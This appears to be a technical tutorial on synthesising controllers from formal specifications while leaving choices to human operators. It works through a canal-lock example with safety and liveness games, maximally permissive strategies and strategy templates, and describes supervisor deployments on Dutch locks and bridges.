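# Combining human choices with automatically synthesised strategies under formal guarantees

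## Synthesised controllers and the places where a person can act

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a specification, a precise statement of what a system must always avoid and what it must eventually do. A designer supplies the specification and a model of the system, and an algorithm either returns a controller that meets the specification for every behaviour of its environment or shows that no such controller exists. A reactive system, such as a lift, keeps taking inputs and giving outputs for as long as it has power. Formal verification, by contrast, checks a design that an engineer has already made. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* lists a circuit that shares out access to a standard on-chip bus and a driver for an Intel network controller among the early real-world successes of synthesis.

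Many systems that would benefit from automatic synthesis have an operator, a person who chooses, commands or overrides while the system runs. Synthesis usually produces a controller that fixes every move, which leaves the operator nothing to decide. Several lines of research try to return some of those decisions to the operator while keeping the formal guarantees.

### A lock with two gates

A canal lock is a chamber between two stretches of water at different levels, with a gate at each end. A boat enters through one gate, the water in the chamber rises or falls, and the boat leaves through the other. The gates must never be open at the same time, or water from the upper side would run straight through.

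*Supervisory Control Synthesis for a Waterway Lock*, by Reijnen, Goorden and colleagues, describes a controller synthesised for Lock III at Tilburg in the Netherlands. The operator watches the lock on camera from a remote control centre and has 25 commands for its gates, valves and traffic lights, including an emergency stop. One safety rule forbids opening a gate while the water levels on its two sides differ, or while a gate or valve at the opposite end is not closed. The model of the uncontrolled lock has about 6 × 10³² possible states, and the specification has 234 requirements. An ordinary laptop computed the controller in a few seconds, and the team ran the resulting code in an experimental set-up. The Dutch waterways authority is now ready to use this approach as standard when it renovates locks and movable bridges, according to IO+'s *Synthesis-Based Engineering for bridge and lock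 renovations* (2025).

A toy version with six situations is enough to explain the ideas.

| Situation | Who moves | Moves, and where they lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both closed | Controller | Open upstream → upstream open; open downstream → downstream open; wait → both closed |
| Upstream open | Controller | Start closing → upstream closing |
| Upstream closing | Controller | Let it finish → both closed; start the downstream gate → downstream started early |
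| Downstream started early | Machinery | Upstream gate shuts first → downstream open; downstream gate opens first → both open |
| Downstream open | Controller | Close → both closed |
| Both open (forbidden) | Nobody | The lock stays here |

The toy model leaves out the water levels and treats closing the downstream gate as a single step. As in the real system, if the downstream gate starts to move while the upstream gate is still closing, the outcome depends on which gate's hydraulics are faster, which the controller cannot affect.

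Computer scientists call such a map a game graph. It has finitely many situations, and either the controller or its environment chooses the next move at each one. Here the environment is the lock's hydraulic machinery. The machinery has no goals of its own, but treating it as an opponent means that any guarantee covers the worst case.

### Plays, requirements and winning

The two sides take turns, each moving at its own situations, and the resulting endless sequence of situations is a play. For example, the play "both closed, upstream open, upstream closing, both closed, downstream open, both closed, and so on" takes boats down the canal. A strategy is a rule that gives one or more allowed next moves for each history of play. Textbook definitions usually allow exactly one, a convention that matters later. A strategy is winning if every play that can arise under it meets the specification,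 whatever the environment does. The winning region is the set of situations from which a winning strategy exists.

The lock has two requirements. The first, that the gates never stand open together, is a safety objective, meaning that something bad must never happen. The second, that the downstream gate opens again and again, is a liveness objective, meaning that something good must eventually happen or keep happening. The difference matters once people are making choices. As *Games on Graphs* (2024) notes, a violation of a safety condition shows after finitely many moves, in this case as soon as both gates are open. A violation of the liveness requirement can't be identified at any particular moment, because the downstream gate might still open however long it has been shut, so no single decision to wait breaks the requirement.

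Engineers usually write such requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the standard definitions. "Always p", written G p, holds of a play if p is true at every step. "Eventually p", written F p, holds if p is true at some step, now or later. The operators nest. G F p means that at every step there is still a p to come, so p recurs for ever; their example is a robot that must periodically survey a kitchen. Reversing the order gives F G p, which means that from some point on p stays true. The whole specification of the lock fits on one line:

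$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{both open}) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,(\text{downstream open})$$

The situation "both open" is already lost. "Downstream started early" is also lost, because the machinery chooses the next move there and one of its two moves leads to disaster. From each of the other four situations, the controller can keep the lock safe, provided that it lets the gate finish closing in "upstream closing". It can also get back to "both closed" from any of these four and open the downstream gate from there, so the same four situations form the winning region for the two requirements together.

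Temporal formulas come in endless variety, and algorithms want one standard form. A parity objective attaches a whole number to each situation and counts a play as won if the highest number seen infinitely often is even. For the lock, write 2 on "downstream open" and 1 on everything else. A play that opens the downstream gate again and again sees 2 infinitely often, and wins. A play that leaves the gate shut from some point on sees only 1s from then on, and loses. So does a play that reaches "both open", because it never gets out. Two numbers have captured both requirements. All formulas of linear temporal logic reduce to this form, though generally on a larger graph whose situations also record which obligations are outstanding. (Finkbeiner uses the lowest number where others use the highest. Nothing of substance hangs on it.)

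The algorithm first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a play step by step and keeps track of those obligations. For "every request eventually gets a grant", the automaton needs only two states, one for when a request is pending and one for when none is. The algorithm then combines the automaton with the map of the system into a new graph, in which each situation pairs the system's position with its outstanding obligations. It solves the parity game on this graph, sorting every situation into one side's winning region or the other's. Finally, it extracts a winning strategy as a finite-state machine, which an engineer can turn into code. The translation takes the most computation. Finkbeiner gives its complexity as doubly exponential in the length of the formula, whereas solving a safety game takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

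This works because of two facts about parity games, which Walukiewicz's *Synthesis with finite automata* states as a single theorem. Every situation is winning for one side or the other, so the sorting leaves no undecided cases. The winner also never needs to remember the past, because one fixed move for each situation is enough.

The resulting proof is about the model. If a sensor at Tilburg reports "closed" while the gate is ajar, water runs through even though the theorem still holds. Tumova and colleagues make the same point about robots, for which perfect models of the machine and its surroundings cannot be obtained.

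### Where the methods come from

The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957. According to Thomas's summary in *Solution of Church's Problem*, Church asked for a finite-state procedure that turns any input sequence, letter by letter, into an output sequence so that the pair satisfies a given specification.

A specification can have a correct output for every input and still be impossible to implement, because a device must produce its output letter by letter while the input is still arriving. Walukiewicz gives an example in which the output must contain finitely many 1s exactly when the input contains infinitely many. Every complete input has a suitable output. But if a device keeps receiving 0s, it must eventually output a 1, because an input of only 0s requires infinitely many 1s in the output. If the input then has a single 1 followed by more 0s, the device must output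 another 1 for the same reason. Repeating this forever puts infinitely many 1s in both sequences, which the specification rules out.

J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by treating it as a game between system and environment. Their solution was far too slow to be practical because its first stage translates formulas of a very expressive logic into automata, and the computation this requires grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Finkbeiner quotes Larry Stockmeyer's 1974 thesis, which concluded that "any attempt to find an efficient algorithm for the problem is foredoomed". Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science a few years later, greatly reduced the computation required, though it remained very large.

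Some methods of the early 1980s extracted a program from a proof that its specification was satisfiable. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016) explain in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* that, for a system with inputs, such a program is correct for some behaviours of the environment but may fail for others. In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner, along with two other groups working at the same time, argued for the view set out above, that the right model is a game, possibly an infinite one, in which a correct system is a winning strategy.

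Control engineers had meanwhile developed a related idea. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham started with an existing machine, the plant, and sought a supervisor to restrain it. The supervisor can disable some events but not others. They looked for the largest set of behaviours that stays within the rules and that a supervisor can enforce, which means finding the supervisor that forbids least. Such a supervisor may allow several events at a given moment. Ehlers and colleagues observe that one of these then occurs, selected by a mechanism in the plant that the theory does not model. An operator can make this selection, which the computer scientists' tradition did not leave open to a person.

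### One move per situation

In the toy lock, the controller has a real choice in only two situations, "both closed" and "upstream closing", so there are six ways to fix one move per situation. Only one of the six meets both requirements from everywhere in the winning region, and this is the controller the ordinary method returns. It opens the downstream gate in "both closed" and lets the upstream gate finish closing in "upstream closing". Started with both gates closed, it opens and shuts the downstream gate forever and never operates the upstream one, so no boat gets through even though the controller is provably correct.

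Walukiewicz warns that specifications that are not accurate enough are very likely to produce "strange" solutions like this. The obvious fix is to require that the upstream gate also opens again and again. The controller can then no longer make the same move every time it is in a given situation, because when both gates are closed it must sometimes open one and sometimes the other. It needs one bit of memory to record which gate opened last. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) uses a game with the same structure to show where memory becomes necessary.

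The repaired controller alternates the two gates, so boats move, but the operator still has nothing to do. Suppose a barge has entered from upstream, the gate has just shut behind it, and the camera shows a second barge arriving. A sensible operator would reopen the upstream gate and take both down together. The safety rule and the liveness requirements allow this, since one extra opening upstream doesn't change what happens infinitely often. But the controller doesn't allow it, because its memory bit is already set to the downstream gate.

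The specification therefore allows several behaviours, and the strategy fixes one of them. The same thing happens in other textbook examples. Finkbeiner considers an arbiter, a circuit that must answer every request from two clients for a shared resource without ever serving both at once. One correct arbiter has five states and responds to the requests as they come in. A much simpler one ignores the requests and serves the clients in strict alternation. Both satisfy the specification, so the algorithm may return either.

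The robotic lawnmower in *Automated synthesis of reliable and efficient systems through game theory* (Randour, 2012) shows what a person can lose when a synthesised controller makes every choice. The mower works "without any human intervention". It must cut the grass infinitely often, never run out of battery or fuel, and average less than ten time units per action. In sunshine it can mow slowly or fast, but the noise of fast mowing may bring out a cat that attacks the mower and sends it home for repairs. The synthesised controller never mows fast, because an adversary could send the cat every time. Randour notes that other acceptable controllers may exist. For example, a controller could mow fast once when it has a unit of battery and a unit of fuel. This would break none of the requirements even if the cat attacked, because a single delay does not change a long-run average. Under the synthesised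 controller, a gardener who knows that the cat is asleep indoors cannot use that knowledge to have the lawn mowed faster.

A strategy with one move per situation is attractive because it uses no memory or randomness, which makes it the simplest kind. Randour reports that researchers generally believe simple strategies make for controllers that are easier to conceive and cheaper to produce and maintain. But Randour doubts whether the usual measure of simplicity, the number of memory states, matches what an engineer would call simple. The measure is also doubtful for a system with an operator, because it does not count open decisions as an advantage of a strategy.

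### Where a person can act

A person can enter this scheme in four places, and the guarantee changes its meaning from one to the next.

The nearest place where a person can act is the controller's own turn, if the strategy returns a set of permitted moves and the operator picks one. In "both closed", the operator may open the upstream gate, open the downstream gate, or wait. In "upstream closing", only one move is permitted, because starting the downstream gate early would leave the winning region. The guarantee is then that every play in which the operator keeps to the permitted moves meets the specification. For the safety rule, a list of permitted moves for each situation is enough. The liveness requirement also needs a condition on the long run, because an operator could violate it by waiting for ever, even though each single wait is harmless. Some designs let the operator propose any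 move and add a shield, a component that restricts or replaces a proposal that would break the specification. If the model includes probabilities for what the machinery does, the guarantee may become a bound on the chance of failure.

Alternatively, the person can be another player, who decides what happens in certain situations. If the operator decides in "both closed" and the controller decides everywhere else, the lock remains safe whatever the operator does. But there is no guarantee that the downstream gate opens again and again, because the operator may wait for ever or use only the upstream gate. The designer can restore this guarantee by adding an assumption about the operator, for instance that they do not put off the downstream gate for ever. The specification is then guaranteed for every operator behaviour that satisfies the assumption, but not for others.

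Real designs can mix these two roles. At Tilburg, Reijnen and colleagues model a button push as an event that the supervisor cannot prevent, although it can keep the gate from moving. This makes the operator a player. The operator also chooses among permitted moves, because a gate starts to open only if its button is down and every safety rule allows it.

A person who takes over control goes further and acts in place of the controller for a while, either because something has come up that the model leaves out or because the controller has requested help. The guarantee covers the periods when the controller acts, but it covers the periods when the person acts only as far as some model of that person supports. It resumes only if the person returns control in a situation inside the winning region. If the operator of a lock starts the downstream gate early and then gives control back, the lock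 is in a situation from which no controller can guarantee anything.

The last place a person can act is before the system runs, when someone has to write the specification. Tumova and colleagues list several ways to make that easier: structured English, graphical editors, translation from ordinary language by language models, and learning a formula from examples of good and bad behaviour. A person can also check what the algorithm returns and revise the specification. For example, anyone who watched a minute of simulation would have seen that the lock never opened its upstream gate, and would have added the missing requirement. The controller is then guaranteed to meet the final specification, even if that specification doesn't capture what the person intended.

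## Computing every safe choice in advance

When the specification is a safety objective, an algorithm can compute all safe moves before the system starts, and the operator can then choose freely among them. The algorithm deletes states from the game graph until the environment cannot force the play out of those that remain.

### Deleting the lost situations

The algorithm starts with every situation that the specification allows. It then deletes each one from which the environment can force the play out of this set in one step. Where the environment moves, a single exit is enough, because the environment may take it. Where the controller moves, every move has to lead out, because otherwise the controller can take one that stays in. The algorithm repeats this on the smaller set until nothing changes. In symbols, let S be the allowed situations, and let Pre(W) be those from which the controller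 can make sure that the next situation lies in W. Then

$$W_0 = S, \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i \cap \mathrm{Pre}(W_i).$$

The sets can only shrink, so on a finite map they stop changing after finitely many rounds. The final set, called a fixpoint, is the winning region.

On the toy lock, the algorithm starts with five situations, all except "both open". The first round deletes "downstream started early", because the machinery makes the next move there and the downstream gate may open first. In the second round, starting the downstream gate from "upstream closing" would leave the remaining set, but another move stays within it, so "upstream closing" is kept. The second round deletes nothing, so the algorithm stops with four situations. The permitted moves are those that lead from one remaining situation to another.

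| Situation | Permitted | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Both closed | Open upstream; open downstream; wait | None |
| Upstream open | Start closing | None |
| Upstream closing | Let it finish | Start the downstream gate |
| Downstream open | Close | None |

On a real control panel, the button for the downstream gate would do nothing while the upstream gate was closing, and would work again once the upstream gate had shut.

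Deletions can spread backwards. Suppose a wiring fault always started opening the downstream gate as soon as the upstream gate began to close. The state "upstream closing" would then have only the dangerous move, so the algorithm would delete that state. It would then delete "upstream open", whose only move leads to "upstream closing". With both gates closed, the operator could still wait or open the downstream gate, but the upstream button would be disabled, three moves before the accident.

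### Why there is one largest safe set

An operator who makes only permitted moves never leaves the surviving region. Permitted moves stay inside it by definition, and the algorithm has already deleted every situation from which the environment could leave the region. The operator also never gets stuck, because every surviving situation where it is the controller's turn has at least one permitted move.

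Conversely, no safe strategy ever uses a disabled move. From a situation deleted in the first round, the environment can force the play into a forbidden situation in one step. From one deleted in the second round, it can force the play into a forbidden situation or one deleted in the first round, and so on. So the environment can force an accident in finitely many steps from any deleted situation, and a strategy that allows even one move into a deleted situation is not winning.

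The list of permitted moves is therefore a maximally permissive strategy, meaning a winning strategy that allows every play that any other winning strategy allows. A lock keeper who always holds the gate for a second barge can change shifts with one who never does, even in the middle of a passage, without risk to the guarantee.

"Largest" is relative to the map. If the upstream hydraulics at some lock always finished first in practice, starting the downstream gate early would do no harm there. But the map allows either gate to finish first, so the command stays disabled. A designer can give the operator that move only by changing the map, and the guarantee then depends on the upstream hydraulics always finishing first.

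A good implementation handles each move at most once, so its running time is linear in the number of situations and moves on the map. For each situation where the controller moves, it keeps a count of the moves that lead to situations not yet deleted. When it deletes a situation, it looks only at the moves leading into that situation and lowers the counts for the controller's situations where those moves start. If a count reaches zero, it deletes that situation too.

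### Safety that depends on speed

The list for the lock works because each situation on the map records everything that matters for safety. A car's position is not enough, because whether it is safe also depends on where the car was one step before. Suppose a car moves a whole number of metres in each time step and can change that number by at most one from one step to the next, with a wall at metre 10. If the car reached metre 6 from metre 3, it can go on to 8, then to 9, and stop. If it reached metre 6 from metre 2, it must move at least three metres in the next step and at least two in the one after, which would take it to metre 11 or beyond.

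Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, treat such requirements in general. They define speed, acceleration and so on by repeated differences between successive situations, with Δτ for the length of a time step:

$$\partial^0_t = s_t, \qquad \partial^k_t = \frac{\partial^{k-1}_t - \partial^{k-1}_{t-1}}{\Delta\tau}.$$

A speed limit has order 1, a limit on acceleration order 2, and a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, order 3. Checking a requirement of order k takes k + 1 successive situations. The obvious method treats each run of k + 1 situations as one situation in a much bigger map and applies the deletion algorithm there. Cano and colleagues show that runs of k are enough, because the situation a move leads to completes the run of k + 1. The result is again a maximally permissive strategy, which lists the permitted moves for each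 run of k situations.

Less memory is not enough in general. For every k ≥ 2, there is a game in which the environment reveals a 0 or a 1, the play passes through k − 1 identical-looking cells, and the controller must then repeat the digit. A strategy that remembers the last k situations still has the digit in memory, but one that remembers only k − 1 has just the identical cells, so it makes the same choice in both cases and loses in one of them.

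The shorter memory saves a lot of computation. The team tested the methods on ten versions of a vehicle on a grid, with a 60-second timeout for each. The obvious method timed out on four. In one of the others, with limits up to order 5, it took 52.8 seconds and used 4.7 gigabytes, compared with 8.1 seconds and 0.8 gigabytes with the shorter memory. A third method works in layers, solving the lower-order limits first and dropping whatever they rule out before going on to the next. It took 2.5 seconds and used 0.13 gigabytes. The layered method was slightly slower than the direct one in two tests where the early layers ruled out nothing, and none of the three methods completed one of the tests.

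Because of the extra memory, a driver's command may work at a given spot on one approach but have no effect there on the next. The driver could not tell why from a display that showed only the car's position.

### Control envelopes

Trains and cars move continuously through infinitely many positions and speeds, so no algorithm can delete their situations one by one. In *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) instead use formulas to describe the permitted moves. They compute a control envelope, which is a whole family of safe controllers, from a game that mixes program steps with differential equations. They want the whole family partly because train software can then be tuned for fuel economy as conditions change, while still keeping to the speed limit.

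In their small example, a quantity x moves at speed v and must be positive at the end of every round. The controller starts each round by either adding a number a to v any number of times, or subtracting 1 from v and giving a any new value. The environment then lets x move for any length of time. Working backwards from the end of the round shows that the controller must finish its turn with x positive and v at least 0, or the environment could let x drift below zero. When x is positive, subtraction is therefore safe exactly when v is at least 1. Addition is safe if v is already at least 0, or if a is positive, because enough additions will bring v up to 0. Software can check these conditions at each decision and offer only the safe actions.

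Kabra and colleagues prove that a largest envelope always exists. The practical algorithm may return a smaller one, because it relies on invariants (conditions that hold on every pass through a loop) and may not find the weakest ones. Every controller in the smaller envelope is still safe, but the operator loses some safe choices.

### Supervisors that forbid and never command

The supervisory control theory of Ramadge and Wonham models the plant as an automaton whose transitions are labelled with events, and looks for the supervisor that forbids as little as possible. The supervisor can disable controllable events, typically signals to a motor or a lamp, but not uncontrollable ones, typically sensor readings. After each sequence of events, it specifies the set of events that may come next, which always includes every uncontrollable event, but it cannot force any of them to happen.

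*Supervisor Synthesis*, by Fokkink, Goorden and colleagues, illustrates this with two parts of a lock: a gate motor that is on or off, and a sensor that shows whether the water is level on both sides of the gate. The motor may start only when the water is level, so the supervisor blocks one event in one of the four combined states, switching the motor on when the water is not level. The motor can still end up running with unequal water if the level changes after it starts, because the requirement covers only the start. If the requirement were that the motor must never run with unequal water, the motor could never start. The supervisor cannot prevent the sensor from changing, so running with level water would be one uncontrollable event away from a violation, and the algorithm would delete the state in which the motor runs with level water too. An overly strict requirement can remove far more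 of the operator's choices than the person who wrote it expects.

This form of control suits an operator because it lets them decide when to act. In the scheme Fokkink and colleagues describe, the operator of a movable bridge stops the traffic and raises the deck when a ship needs to pass, and the supervisor blocks the command to raise the deck while the barriers are open.

The control software generated from the supervisor turns permissions into commands, switching the motor on once the button is down and the rules allow it. In *The Road Ahead for Supervisor Synthesis*, Goorden, Moormann and colleagues name two properties that the supervisor needs for this to work. The first is finite response, meaning that the software cannot go on triggering events for ever. The second is confluence, meaning that the software ends in the same state whatever order it triggers events in; otherwise, the same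 button press could have different results.

### Keeping a way back

Supervisory control also requires a kind of progress. The designer marks the states that end a complete cycle of work. For a bridge, these are the states in which the deck is closed, the barriers are open and the lights are green. A supervisor is nonblocking if the plant can always reach a marked state.

A game that requires progress, meaning that play must keep returning to certain situations, generally has no maximally permissive strategy, but supervisory control does have one. *A Reactive Synthesis Approach to Supervisory Control of Terminating Processes* (Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt, 2020) explains why by rewriting the problem as a game between the supervisor and the plant. The theory assumes that the plant will eventually reach a marked state by itself unless the supervisor prevents it, so the supervisor only has to keep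 a path to such a state open and doesn't have to force progress.

The algorithm repeats two steps until neither deletes anything. It first deletes every state that has no path through the surviving states to a marked state, then every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state. In the ten-state example that Schmuck and colleagues use, the plant can move back and forth between two states, or stay in a third, without ever reaching a marked state. An algorithm that treats the plant as an opponent rejects all three, because an opponent would avoid the marked states. The supervisory version keeps them because each has a path to a marked state.

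The resulting supervisor gives sensible permissions for every winning state, including those the plant should never reach under supervision. If a fault makes the plant deviate from its model and the plant later returns to a winning state, the supervisor can resume. A classical supervisor may permit anything after such a deviation, because its designers assume that none will occur.

### Locks and bridges in the Netherlands

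The largest published uses with operators are on Dutch waterways, and include Lock III at Tilburg and the Algera complex near Rotterdam, a lock with a movable bridge across it. Reijnen, Goorden and colleagues (2020) synthesised a supervisor for the Algera complex in *Modeling for supervisor synthesis*. The supervisor controls 80 actuators using 96 sensors, and the operator has 63 commands.

| System | Requirements | States without supervisor | States with supervisor | Computing time |
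|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock III, Tilburg | 234 | 6.0 × 10³² | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | A few seconds |
| Algera lock alone | 306 | 1.2 × 10³⁴ | 1.1 × 10²² | 2 seconds |
| Algera bridge alone | 155 | 1.9 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10¹² | 114 seconds |
| Algera lock and bridge | 491 | 2.3 × 10⁵⁷ | 4.5 × 10³⁴ | About 35 minutes |

No computer could visit so many states one at a time, even with a linear-time algorithm. The tools instead store sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compact form for logical conditions, and the amount of computation depends on how well the sets compress. The Algera bridge has far fewer states than the lock, but its computation took over fifty times as long. For Lock III, Goorden and colleagues report that a bad ordering of the variables can lengthen the computation from a few seconds to a few hours.

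The requirements resemble rules an engineer would write, such as one that allows the barriers to open only when the bridge is closed. For the Algera complex, synthesis added conditions to only two kinds of event, opening the gates and closing the paddles that let water through them. The written rules were already sufficient for all other events, so synthesis mainly contributed the proof that they were.

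Reijnen and colleagues gave the simulated lock at Tilburg normal and unsafe commands, and the unsafe ones had no effect. For the Algera complex, the team ran the waterways authority's acceptance tests in simulation, covering normal operation and emergency stops but not broken components. Every test but one went as the protocols described. The failed test exposed a missing requirement, that the gates on the bridge side may close only while the bridge's traffic lights for boats are red. The authority has since added it to its safety requirements.

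A maximally permissive supervisor makes this kind of omission more serious. A controller with one fixed move per situation might never close the gates on a green light, but a supervisor that forbids as little as possible is certain to allow it, because no rule prohibits it. The operator is then the only safeguard. Dutch lock keepers have been in that position with ordinary software. Fokkink's *Formal Stuff can be Surprisingly Useful* reproduces a 2019 news report about unreliable control software on the bridges and locks of the Afsluitdijk, a long sea dam. There had been no accidents, which a regional broadcaster attributed to alert bridge and lock keepers.

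Engineers have also caught mistakes before testing. They charted which components of Lock III shared requirements and noticed that one of four similar stop buttons had fewer links than the others, because someone had copied a rule and left the wrong button's name in it.

*Supervisor Synthesis* reports that its generated code successfully ran the Oisterwijksebaan bridge, a rotating bridge in Tilburg, in live use. The bridge's supervisor is fault-tolerant, as is one that engineers designed for the Algera bridge. The Algera supervisor keeps the bridge working when one of a pair of stop signs fails, and allows restricted operation when one of a pair of barriers sticks in the closed position. In such designs, a fault removes some of the operator's choices but not all of them. Engineers have also developed supervisors for a family of 17 bridges from a shared library of standard parts.

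### Waiting for ever

A bridge that stays open forever, with its barriers down and its lights red, meets every safety requirement. Fokkink and colleagues use this example to explain why a supervisor must also be nonblocking, so that the operator can always close the bridge and let the traffic through. But nonblocking guarantees only that the operator can do this. The theory assumes that the plant will move on by itself, which at a bridge or a lock means assuming that the operator will eventually press the button.

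Even an emergency stop falls partly outside the guarantee. A supervisor can prevent a gate from starting to move after someone presses the emergency button, but it cannot make a moving gate stop. Synthesis had not established that the actuators always stop when the operator presses the button, so after the Algera tests, Reijnen and colleagues listed this as still worth verifying.

In the toy lock, the permitted list has the same gap, because "wait" is on it whenever both gates are closed. Removing "wait" would prevent endless waiting, but it would also forbid a harmless one-step pause. A list of moves for each situation cannot allow every finite wait while excluding the infinite one.

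## Leaving choices open when something must eventually happen

Even with memory, a strategy that lists permitted moves cannot let the operator wait for any finite time while preventing them from waiting forever. Methods for liveness therefore either give the operator a deadline or replace the list with rules about long-run behaviour.

### Why there is no largest winning strategy

The rule "whenever both gates are closed, wait n times and then open the downstream gate" is a winning strategy for every n, because the gate opens once every n + 2 steps. But no single winning strategy can allow every play that these rules allow. A strategy decides what to allow from the history so far. After five waits, such a strategy would have to allow a sixth, because the rule with n = 6 does, and the same argument applies after any number of waits. A keeper could therefore wait for ever without making a forbidden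 move, and that play loses.

Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, in *Permissive strategies* (2002), proved that no largest winning strategy exists in any game that is not essentially a safety game. Suppose some endless play stays inside the winning region but loses. Take any winning strategy and extend it to also allow the first k moves of the losing play before continuing as usual. The extended strategy still wins for every k, because the play is still in the winning region after those moves. But a strategy that covered all these extensions would allow every finite beginning of the losing play, and therefore the whole play. So a largest winning strategy exists only if every play that stays in the winning region wins. The toy lock has no such strategy, because endless waiting stays in the winning region and loses.

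### A counter with a limit

Bernet and colleagues settle for a strategy that covers the simplest winning strategies, the memoryless ones, which allow a fixed set of moves in each situation whatever happened before. They call a winning strategy permissive if it allows every play that any memoryless winning strategy allows, and they show that every parity game has one. Permissive strategies are useful partly because a controller with alternatives can carry on when some of its moves are temporarily unavailable.

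The construction turns the parity game into a safety game. In the parity version of the lock, "downstream open" has the number 2 and the other five situations have the number 1. A memoryless winning strategy never returns to the same situation numbered 1 without passing a 2, because the play could then repeat that loop for ever and lose. The play therefore visits at most five situations numbered 1 between two openings of the downstream gate. The algorithm adds a counter that goes up by one when the play leaves a 1 and returns to zero when it leaves a 2. Keeping the counter from exceeding five is a safety objective, so the deletion algorithm can compute the largest strategy for it on a map that pairs each situation with a count.

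Nobody has to store that bigger map. A lower count is never worse than a higher one, so one threshold per situation describes the whole strategy:

| Situation | Highest count from which the controller still wins |
|---|---|
| Both closed | 4 |
| Upstream open | 2 |
| Upstream closing | 3 |
| Downstream open | 5 |
| Downstream started early | None |
| Both open | None |

The strategy permits a move if the count after the move is no higher than the threshold of the resulting situation. A keeper who starts with both gates closed and the counter at zero may wait four times, after which the only permitted move is "open downstream". Alternatively, the keeper may let one boat in from upstream and wait once. The keeper may not then reopen the upstream gate for a second boat, because that would lead to "upstream open" with a count of 4, which is above that situation's threshold.

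A limit of seven would let the second barge in, and a limit of eight would also leave time to wait. Each limit gives a winning strategy, and raising the limit always allows more choices, so there is no best limit.

With more numbers, the algorithm keeps one counter for each odd number and treats the counters as the digits of a single number. (In Bernet and colleagues' version, the lowest number determines the outcome, so their order is the reverse of the one here.) An even number resets the counters of all smaller odd numbers. An odd number adds one to its own counter and resets the smaller ones, and a full counter carries over to the next higher odd number. The play is lost when the counter of the highest odd number overflows. For n situations and d different numbers, computing the thresholds takes time of order $n^{d/2+1}$, which matched the best bound then known for finding the winning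 region alone.

This strategy requires no assumptions about the keeper, because the downstream gate opens before the counter runs out whichever of the working buttons the keeper presses. But the deadline of four waits comes from counting situations on a map and does not depend on how many boats are waiting.

### Rules about the long run

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, use no deadline. They compute a strategy template, which is a short list of local rules on the controller's moves. Every strategy that follows these rules is winning. In a formula, a move e is true at the step where the play makes that move.

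An unsafe move is one that the controller must never make. For a set S of unsafe moves, the rule is

$$\Psi_{\text{unsafe}}(S) = \mathbf{G} \bigwedge_{e \in S} \neg e.$$

At the lock, S contains "start the downstream gate" while the upstream gate is closing.

A co-live move is one that the controller may make only finitely often. For a set D of co-live moves,

$$\Psi_{\text{colive}}(D) = \bigwedge_{e \in D} \mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg e.$$

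Suppose the canal above the lock will close permanently, so the upstream gate must stay shut from some point on. "Open upstream" then becomes co-live, which means the keeper may use it only finitely many times.

A live-group is a set of moves that the controller must not put off for ever. Let src(H) be the situations where the moves of the group H start. If the play keeps returning to any of these situations, it must also keep making some move from the group:

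$$\Psi_{\text{live}}(H_1, \dots, H_k) = \bigwedge_{i} \big(\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\mathrm{src}(H_i) \Rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,H_i\big).$$

The move may start anywhere in the group, not necessarily at the situation that keeps recurring.

The template for the lock's original two requirements consists of the unsafe move above and one live-group, whose only member is the move "open downstream" from "both closed". Every rule of the form "wait n times, then open" follows this template, and so does a keeper who waits a little longer each time.

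This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because a template is a condition on whole plays and does not determine from the history whether the next wait is allowed. The specification is also a condition on whole plays, and it already determines which strategies win. But only the template shows the keeper which button matters in which situation.

### Computing the template

Suppose the goal is to visit a set of target situations again and again. The algorithm of Anand and colleagues works as follows.

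1. Find the winning region for this goal, and mark every controller move that leaves it as unsafe.
2. Delete everything outside the winning region, and start a set that contains only the targets.
3. Add every situation from which the play is bound to reach the set, whatever either side does. Call the result A.
4. Find the situations B from which the controller can enter A in one move, and make the moves from B into A a new live-group.
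5. Replace the set with A and B together. If it does not yet cover the whole winning region, return to line 3.

In the lock example, the target is "downstream open". Line 1 finds the same four situations as before and marks the early start of the downstream gate as unsafe. Line 2 deletes "downstream started early" and "both open". Line 3 finds no other situation that must lead to "downstream open", because a keeper with both gates closed can do something else. The controller can reach "downstream open" from "both closed" in one move, so line 4 makes "open downstream" a live-group.

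The second pass starts with "downstream open" and "both closed". "Upstream closing" has only one move left, which leads to "both closed", and "upstream open" leads to "upstream closing". The play is therefore bound to reach the set from both, and the set covers the whole winning region. The algorithm stops there. (As printed, it first adds a group of all the remaining moves, which changes nothing because every endless play satisfies it.)

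If the keeper could hold the upstream gate open indefinitely, the system could stay in "upstream open" forever. The second pass would then add a live-group that requires the keeper to start closing the gate eventually.

We can show that every play that follows the rules wins by labelling each situation with the pass in which it joined the set, and the targets with 0. If the lowest label that occurs infinitely often in such a play were above 0, then from each situation with that label, either the play would be bound to reach a lower label or a live-group would require moves towards one. Either way, a lower label would occur infinitely often, which is a contradiction.

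With n situations and m moves, the loop makes at most n passes of at most m steps each, so the algorithm takes time of order nm. The standard method for finding the winning region takes time of the same order. Computing templates for "from some point on, stay in this set" also takes time of order nm, and computing templates for safety takes time of order m.

### Higher numbers

For a general parity objective, the algorithm is recursive and builds on Zielonka's algorithm, a standard way to solve parity games. Let d be the highest number on the map.

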